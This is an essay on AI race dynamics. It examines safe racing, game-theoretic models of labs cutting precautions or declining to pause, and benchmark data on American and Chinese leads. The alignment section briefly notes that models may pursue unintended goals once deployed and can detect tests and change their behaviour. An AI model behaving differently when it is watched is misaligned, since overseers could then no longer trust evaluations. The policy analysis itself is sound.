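# Can a country race safely to advanced AI while its own companies race each other?

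## What is safe racing, and why do rival companies at home matter to it?

Safe racing is a strategy in which the country leading in artificial intelligence (AI) stays ahead of rival states and uses part of its lead to make its own AI systems safe. Most advocates have in mind the United States as the leader and China as the pursuer. In the United States, several private companies build the most advanced systems and compete with one another for customers, money and staff, but advocates tend to write as if each country were a single competitor.

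A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. It might follow soon after AGI, because AGI could do AI research and speed up the development of its own successors. Writers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

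Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. This is difficult partly because training rewards a system for what it does, regardless of why it does it. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so a system may act quite differently once it is in use. Recent models can also often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. People might be unable to stop a superintelligence that had the wrong goals, so they need to find out whether it would have them before anyone builds it.

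### The argument for safe racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of the argument in *The free world must prevail* (June 2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It comes down to four premises:

1. The country is ahead of every rival state and can stay ahead.
2. The lead is time, namely the months that would pass before the best rival system matched the country's best.
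3. Developers can turn time into safety, by stopping or slowing down while they work on alignment.
4. The country will choose to use its time this way.

If all four hold, the leader can reach superintelligence first and still take care to make it safe. Aschenbrenner thought this might mean delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or moving a large share of computing power from making models more capable to aligning them. With a healthy lead, for which he suggested two years, the United States could use some of that time for such work. With a lead of two months, he saw no margin for safety, because fear of a Chinese intelligence explosion would push the Americans through their own at full speed.

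Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of a large American lead, puts US systems "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. The company thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Several months is closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one, and a single six-month delay could use up most of it. The gap would also close at once if a rival stole the leading model or the research ideas behind it, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security at the labs.

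Many safety measures would shorten a country's lead by far less than months. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, examined the rules under discussion in 2025. These asked the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic misuse. He estimated that they would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands might add another 1%. The United States had about ten times China's computing power, which he equated with a lead of one to two years, and after paying for the rules it would still have about 9.8 times as much. So the argument about leads concerns the measures that would slow a country more, namely long delays and large transfers of computing power to alignment.

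Delay may not make AI much safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present an argument their opponents could make. Alignment research may advance mainly by studying more capable models, and later by using them as researchers, in which case researchers would learn little from an early pause. This is a stronger objection to pausing now than to Aschenbrenner's plan, which saves the delay until very strong models exist and can do much of the alignment work.

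### One country, several decision-makers

The weak premise is that the country will choose to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has, in their view, shown little concern for alignment. Even a president who cared only about safety would face a more basic problem, because the American lead consists of models that belong to companies, and each company decides for itself when to train the next one. No one can make the choice for Aschenbrenner's "we" unless the government takes charge, as he forecast it would.

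Some supporters of safe racing recognize that competition between companies at home is a problem for the strategy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that chip controls would give democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. He relies on a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation to handle the race between companies inside democracies. His version of safe racing therefore also depends on such a framework existing in time, but he reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest regulation his company has asked for.

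Nick Marsh makes the same distinction in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures. In the plan he calls "burn the lead", a committed US government builds a lead of a year or more and uses it up on alignment research. If private labs run the race instead, even a company that worries about alignment must first gather enough computing power to get well ahead of its competitors. Marsh thinks the race is more likely to be run by labs, and that if it is, at least one lab is extremely likely to rush ahead to a misaligned superintelligence. He offers this as a judgement, without data. But he rightly separates a country's lead over other countries from a company's lead over its competitors at home.

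The national lead is how many months a country's best AI is ahead of the best AI of any rival country. The domestic lead is how many months the country's leading lab is ahead of the next lab in the same country. The two leads can differ greatly. Suppose a country has two frontier labs, A and B, and Lab A is one month ahead of Lab B and eight months ahead of the best lab in a rival country. Every lab that keeps working makes one month of progress per month. The table gives each lab's position in months, relative to Lab A's starting point.

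| | Lab A | Lab B | Rival's best lab | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | −1 | −8 | 8 months |
| After A alone stops for 3 months | 0 | +2 | −5 | 7 months |
| After A and B both stop for 6 months | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 months |

Suppose Lab A is one month ahead of Lab B and eight months ahead of the rival country. If Lab A stops for three months to work on alignment, Lab B catches up after one month and is two months ahead when Lab A resumes. The country's lead over its rival falls only from eight months to seven, but its best model now comes from a lab that did not stop, and no company is in a position to use those seven months for safety work. If both labs stop for six months instead, the country is still two months ahead of its rival, and Lab A is still one month ahead of Lab B.

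In general, a lab that wants to stay first can give up no more than the domestic lead if it slows down alone. If all the domestic labs slow down together, they can give up any amount of time less than the national lead. If only some of them agree to slow down, they can give up as much time as their lead over the nearest lab outside the deal. For example, if a third lab were three months behind A, then A and B could stop together for three months before the third lab caught up.

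Slowing down spreads the margin over a longer period without changing its size. If progress is proportional to effort and Lab A moves a fifth of its effort to alignment, its one-month lead lasts five months. At the same rate, the national lead would last forty months.

This example is simplified. Real gaps between labs are hard to measure and shift with each release, and a company can survive being second, so "no company can spend the lead" means that no company can spend it and stay first. But a month may come to matter much more than it does now. Aschenbrenner thought that in an intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and a lab that believed this would be reluctant to give up even one month. Labs may also be watching one another more closely than they watch China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)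 quotes the view that the race to AGI, to the extent there is one, is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

### Why the least cautious lab may decide the outcome

Once Lab B is ahead, the country's most capable system is the one built with less care, and Lab A's three months of alignment work don't protect anyone from it unless B adopts the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, applies this reasoning to Anthropic itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. A company that wants to keep building has an interest in believing this, but whether the argument is sound does not depend on who makes it.

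This can happen even if no lab is reckless. Labs can disagree in good faith about whether a system is safe, and then the most optimistic one goes ahead. Rendall and colleagues discuss this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. If five labs each assess a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance that at least one builds it is about 41%. In a country with a single lab of the same quality, it would be 10%.

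The least cautious lab does not always determine how safe the race is. A careless lab two years behind the frontier does little harm if the leaders have by then learned to align systems of that strength and shared their methods. Some safety methods are also easy to copy, and a lab may adopt them because customers prefer models that follow instructions. The concern is greatest when the careless lab is close to the frontier and the safety methods take time to apply.

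### Three versions of the objection

One argument that company rivalry undermines safe racing is that a lab with a competitor close behind shortens its tests and releases sooner. Anthropic expects this in a close race between American and Chinese labs, where private firms would feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent checks. It gives no reason why the pressure should require a foreign competitor, and a lab loses a customer whether they switch to a domestic rival or a Chinese one. If this argument is right, safety suffers even if nobody ever needs a long pause, because companies also cut routine precautions.

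The claim that companies cannot pause is a separate one, and it holds even for the most conscientious lab. A passage in Anthropic's policy closely fits the worked example. The company promises to delay a model that could automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A lab one month ahead of a domestic rival could hardly meet that condition, however far behind the Chinese labs were. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not commit to it. It does promise that if all competitors at that level can show strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay if it must.

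The obvious fix is a rule that limits speed or risk for every domestic lab at once. Labs A and B could then stop together without either losing its place. The remaining version of the objection is that companies lobby the state against rules, often citing the foreign race as the reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. Companies used this kind of argument before the current AI boom. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for Senate testimony in 2018, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent attributed increased lobbying for deregulation directly to race dynamics.

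Lobbying can also reduce the national lead. Alexander describes how Nvidia, a chipmaker rather than a frontier lab, constantly seeks permission to sell advanced chips to China. He cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculated that one such proposal would have cut the American advantage in computing power from between ten and thirty times to about two times.

Companies have a strong tendency to lobby this way, but there is at least one large exception. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of every model above a threshold of computing power, and for the government to have the power to block the release of models that present unacceptable risks. A lab in Lab A's position has good reason to ask for something like that, since it can slow down and stay first only under a common rule. It may also see an advantage in rules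 that a smaller competitor would struggle to meet.

If China took the lead, its labs could face the same choice as A and B. Anthropic counts 13 top labs in China, only three of which had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A Chinese strategist who promised to use that lead for safety would have to explain which company would stop. This might be easier to resolve in China, which Alexander calls a command economy. A government that can order all its labs to halt on the same day can use its whole national lead, provided that it wants to halt them.

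## Why would competing companies take risks that none of them wants?

Two labs may race fast even if both would prefer a slower, safer race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

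In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Yet a different set of choices might leave every player better off. One well-known model of AI races shows how such an equilibrium can lead labs to cut precautions, and a more recent model shows how it can stop them from slowing down.

### Cutting precautions to win

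*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) imagines several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

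A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the team's "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by a gap of Δ. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the runner-up might then overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only with safety below *s* − Δ, so that is roughly the most it can expect from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

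safety = Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ / *e* is more than 1.

Any higher and it would lose its place, while going lower would add risk for no gain.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the gap grows to 0.5 while enmity stays at 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

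In the 60% case, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. If a rule forced both to take every precaution, the leader would still win, because each company's score would fall to *c* − 1 and the gap would stay at 0.2. The leader would then get 1 and the runner-up 0.5. Without the rule, the leader accepts the extra risk only because more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake.

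As with Labs A and B, the size of its lead over the next team limits how cautious the leader is, even if foreign rivals are far behind. In the model, two equally capable labs in the same country would have no lead over each other and would take no precautions. That prediction is too extreme, because the model leaves out the customers, courts and regulators that could punish a careless company.

### When more teams or more information add to the danger

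To find the average risk, Armstrong and his co-authors drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when μ is low, a team can make up for a lack of skill by taking risks. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so leads tend to shrink as more teams enter. When μ is less than *e*, the average risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

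They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Total ignorance is less odd than it sounds, since a team may know its resources well without knowing how hard AI is to build. With enmity of 1 and μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are known |
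|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three columns, and more information usually does too. A leader that knows a rival is close knows it has to cut its precautions. A team that knows nothing weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster if it wins, and with few rivals it may take every precaution.

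Adding teams can lower the risk, however, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take chances then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With enmity of 0.5 and a value of skill (μ) of 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if both enmity and the value of skill are low. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.4, the risk is 73% when all capabilities are known and 82% when they are private.

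Frontier labs are probably closest to the case where capabilities are known, because they release their models and publish test scores, although they can hide their newest systems for a while. In that case, adding teams always makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity between them by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims.

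### How much safety must a month's delay buy?

Teams in that model choose their level of safety once, and the model does not include time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled the choice of how fast to go, which is the choice that matters most for safe racing. He studied what he called the takeoff, the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

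In Gan's model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. It devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Danger comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge builds up each month and lowers both dangers. A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also stays longer at each level. With Gan's main inputs, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time, so slowing down makes the takeoff safer.

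A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab has at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps the value of its business and one of them also wins commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of becoming the leader but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Gan's main result is a hurdle, the amount of danger that a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The formula uses four quantities:

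- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later.
- κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and is 0.075 per month.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. It is one half if there are three labs and the prize is worth three times as much as one lab's business.

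Take three equal labs, and count the value of each business as 1 and the prize as 3. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its total stake is worth 2. Arriving earlier benefits it in two ways. It gains 0.25% a month because its payoff comes sooner. It also gains about 1.67 percentage points in its chance of winning the prize (κ × 1/3 × 2/3). That is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of its stake. In general the gain from better odds is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, so a lab that delays by a month gives up

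*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* = 2.75% of its stake.

In return, the delay makes the world safer. Let *V* be the danger removed if all the labs delay by a month. A lab that delays alone removes only *V*/*N*, because the other labs carry on as before. It accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as what it gives up. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle for a racing lab:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

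For three labs this is 8.3% a month. Under a common rule all the labs delay together, so the delay removes all of *V*. They still arrive in the same order, and no lab's odds get worse. The only remaining disadvantage is that payoffs arrive later, so the hurdle falls to *r*, or 0.25% a month.

The percentages measure cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff. A hurdle of 8.3% means that a month's delay must lower this total by 0.083 to be worth accepting. For comparison, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of about 1.39. If a month's delay would lower the total by between 0.0025 and 0.083, all three labs would accept the delay together, but none would accept it alone.

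Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this last part, because one of the labs wins the prize however fast they all go.

### What the model gives for a race and a common rule

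Gan worked out how fast the labs would go in several cases:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
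| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the row for three racing labs, 18 months and 75%, are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research and chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The model therefore gives no independent evidence that a race would be this fast or this dangerous, but the other rows show what would follow if it were.

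The common rule looks best with no limit on delay, but a country that followed it would then take 51 months longer than three racing labs. Anthropic hopes for a national lead of 12 to 24 months at most, so the version that limits the delay to 12 months is more relevant to safe racing. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is a large gain, but on these inputs, a country that ended all rivalry at home and spent a full year's lead on safety would still face nearly even odds of catastrophe.

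### From three labs to one

Consolidation means bringing a country's frontier development under one organization, which sets *N* to 1 in Gan's formula. The contest term, κ(*N* − 1)π, becomes zero because the lab has no rival to take the prize from. *Nr* becomes *r* because there are no other labs whose losses it could ignore. The hurdle is then 0.25% a month, the same as under a common rule that binds every lab. The formal case for consolidation therefore applies equally to such a rule.

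Merging only some of the labs has a smaller effect. The hurdle is 10.6% with four labs, 8.3% with three and 5% with two. Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Most of the remaining benefit comes from removing the last competitor.

Gan's model omits foreign rivals, which is a serious gap in any argument about safe racing. If a foreign lab competes for the same prize, merging all the domestic labs still leaves two contestants. With two equal labs, the hurdle is 5% and the risk is 53%. A merged American project would start ahead of its Chinese rival, so these figures would not apply directly, and it could give up some of its lead without falling behind. But it would have a reason to hurry that the single-lab formula omits.

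The comparison also gives every lab the same computing power however many labs there are. In a real merger, the new lab would probably pool the old labs' chips and could use them to go faster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms in an industry. They still find that fragmentation is dangerous, because the more firms share the pool, the more of it goes to speed and the less to safety.

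They also identify a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that number, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win (reported by UChicago Harris, 2026, the public policy school where two of the three authors work). Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the threshold and more dangerous when it is above. This favours combining consolidation with public support over restricting access to computing power alone.

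Competition can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied when firms would deploy a risky AI system. A first-mover advantage can lead them to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may instead wait for a rival to deploy first and discover the dangers. This incentive to wait seems weaker in a race to superintelligence, where the rival's deployment could kill everyone.

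### What one careful lab can achieve

If one of Gan's three racing labs cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the level that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would come from all three labs following the limit. A milder limit achieves a similar share of its full effect when only one lab follows it. With a 10% limit, the risk falls to 68% if one lab follows it and to 52% if all three do.

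A fall of 18 points is considerable, but the careful lab bears nearly all the burden. By Gan's formulas, it would finish the takeoff about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty. A company answerable to investors could hardly choose this, and one that did might not remain a frontier lab.

The rivals slow down a little because each now has only one serious competitor, which makes a month's head start slightly less valuable. But for small changes among equal labs, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times one lab's business, which is three times for three labs and eight times for four. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

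Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what one company can do. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This depends largely on credibility, because rivals have to believe that the firm won't speed up again later. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all the labs to go at the common speed would lack that credibility and collapse, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

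### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, labs can also reach the common-rule hurdle without merging if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward. If there are three labs, one lab's extra effort has a third of the effect on both the date when everyone arrives and the danger to everyone. Because both effects shrink by the same proportion, the lab weighs them as the whole industry would.

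This depends on complete and immediate publication. If labs delayed publication, each would have a head start until its findings came out, and any research they kept secret would bring back the incentive to race. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, which is a worse problem for a country trying to stay ahead. Gan mentions this problem but does not model it. Labs that published everything would remove their reason to race one another, but they would also give away much of the national lead they were supposed to use for safety.

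### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Gan's main inputs are pessimistic. He cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, though these do not assume a race at full speed. He therefore repeated the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing labs. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, or from 33 times the hurdle under a common rule to about seven times. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 under the main inputs.

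The main cause of the problem also changes. In the main case, removing the contest by making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it causes, removing the contest closes only a further 39%. The average of the two, 65%, is the contest's share of the gap. In the 25% case that share is 44%, so more of the gap comes from labs ignoring the danger they cause one another. A single lab would have neither problem. A policy that only made leadership less profitable would leave more of the danger in place when the risk was low.

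Much depends on whether delay makes AI safer. If labs learned nothing more about safety over time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow them. He assumes that a month of safety research adds as much knowledge when models are weak as when they are strong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present an argument against early pauses based on the opposite view, that research adds less when models are weak. If that is right, a plan that spends years at low capability would achieve much less than the 69-month figure suggests.

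The model also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, so it cannot show labs cutting their precautions, the danger described in *Racing to the Precipice*. Gan did test what happens if every lab has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their speed. He therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

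The claim that each lab races harder as more labs enter also rests on the main version's assumption that the total danger at a given speed is the same whether there are two labs or five. Each of five labs then contributes only a fifth of it. It may be more natural to assume that every new lab brings its own danger. On that assumption, Gan's alternative formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each one may slow down slightly as others join. In all the cases he calculated, from one lab to five, the total risk still rises with each lab added, because a catastrophe could start in more places. This supports having fewer labs, but the argument no longer depends on each lab becoming more reckless.

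### When rivals can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose one speed for the whole takeoff and cannot react to each other. Real companies can, which may allow them to hold back without a government forcing them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. In this model, safety improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves so that neither gets ahead of safety.

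The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *g* be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up a steady pace together, because each does better by racing even if the other races too. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these values, either can happen. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

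In the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In a worked example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The difference is small, but enough to keep the race going. If both firms instead expect restraint, they can sustain it by threatening to race for good as soon as either one breaks the pace.

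This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that rival labs might restrain themselves, but it applies to two labs that agree on how large the danger is. Restraint would be harder for three or more labs with different views of the risk.

Secrecy makes restraint harder still. If a firm can develop a stronger model internally for some time before its rival finds out, it can build a lead before the rival responds. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if that delay is short enough. Information can help here because firms that react to each other over time can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information makes races more dangerous, but in its model each team chooses only once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up.

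*Racing to Ruin* deals with a harder case, in which a firm that stops can never start again. If each of two firms learns immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.

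Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. Two firms that trust each other moderately might agree to stop on the same day. If each could quickly confirm that the other had stopped, each would be tempted to keep going until it had that confirmation, and the agreement would fail. Even faster detection can solve this problem, because a firm could then safely stop first, knowing that a reasonable rival would soon follow.

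## What does the companies' record show?

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). According to Epoch AI, which runs the index, the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain is worth about four months of ordinary progress. Just over a week later, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named the two models joint leaders.

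OpenAI can't have done four months of work in a week, so it must have had its model nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. The two companies were probably close to level all along. Public scores therefore show release timing better than they show who is ahead in private, but they are still the best available evidence on the size of the domestic and national leads.

### How long could a leading lab have waited?

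A lab that has just set a record could pause until another lab passes it. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates to show how long each pause would have lasted. For every model that set a record between September 2024 and February 2026, it gives the number of days until another American lab released a model with a higher score, and the number of days until a Chinese lab did.

| Record-setting model | Lab | Release | Days until another American lab passed it | Days until a Chinese lab passed it |
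|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sep 2024 | 165 | 130 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 2024 | 104 | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Mar 2025 | 16 | 116 |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 2025 | 216 | 286 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | Jun 2025 | 161 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 103 | 243 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 2025 | 42 | 182 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov 2025 | 23 | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 2025 | 126 | 217 |
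| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 2026 | 112 | 161 |

On average, another American lab took 107 days to catch up with the leader, and a Chinese lab took 197. A leader acting alone could have waited about three and a half months without losing the lead, and all the American labs acting together could have waited about six and a half. The case of Labs A and B, with leads of one month and eight months, is more extreme than the average, but it resembles Google's. Google's two records lasted 16 and 23 days before another American lab caught up, and would have lasted 116 and 182 days if its only competitors had been Chinese.

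The first row is an exception. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, passed OpenAI's o1-mini with its R1 model five weeks before any of OpenAI's American rivals did. An agreement among American labs would not have given OpenAI extra time, because its nearest competitor was abroad.

These figures are rough. A model's score is uncertain by two or three points, and a small difference in score can greatly change the number of days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days, but the table shows 126 because only a later model passed it. The figures also come from a period when no leading lab stopped releasing models. Other labs learned from each release, and they might have taken longer to pass a leader that had stopped.

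The leading company used to stay ahead of its domestic rivals for much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's scores no other lab passed it for 352 days. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, held its record for 47 days, and Fable 5.2 was roughly matched within about a week.

### How far behind are the Chinese labs now?

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight (anyone can download them), so comparing open-weight models with proprietary ones gives a fair idea of the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

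*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, using a different index. It matches each open-weight model to the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had done better. But Kimi had been on sale since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that date the gap was only 52 days.

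Willison also cited a third index, on which the nearest competitor to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October was Kimi, a Chinese model. Claude scored 58 and Kimi 55, while GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

The gap looks wider on other tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so private tests may be a better guide. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*. A national lead of two to four months fits the latest public indexes, but the lead may be longer for the most dangerous skills. Raschka adds that American labs may have reached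 the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

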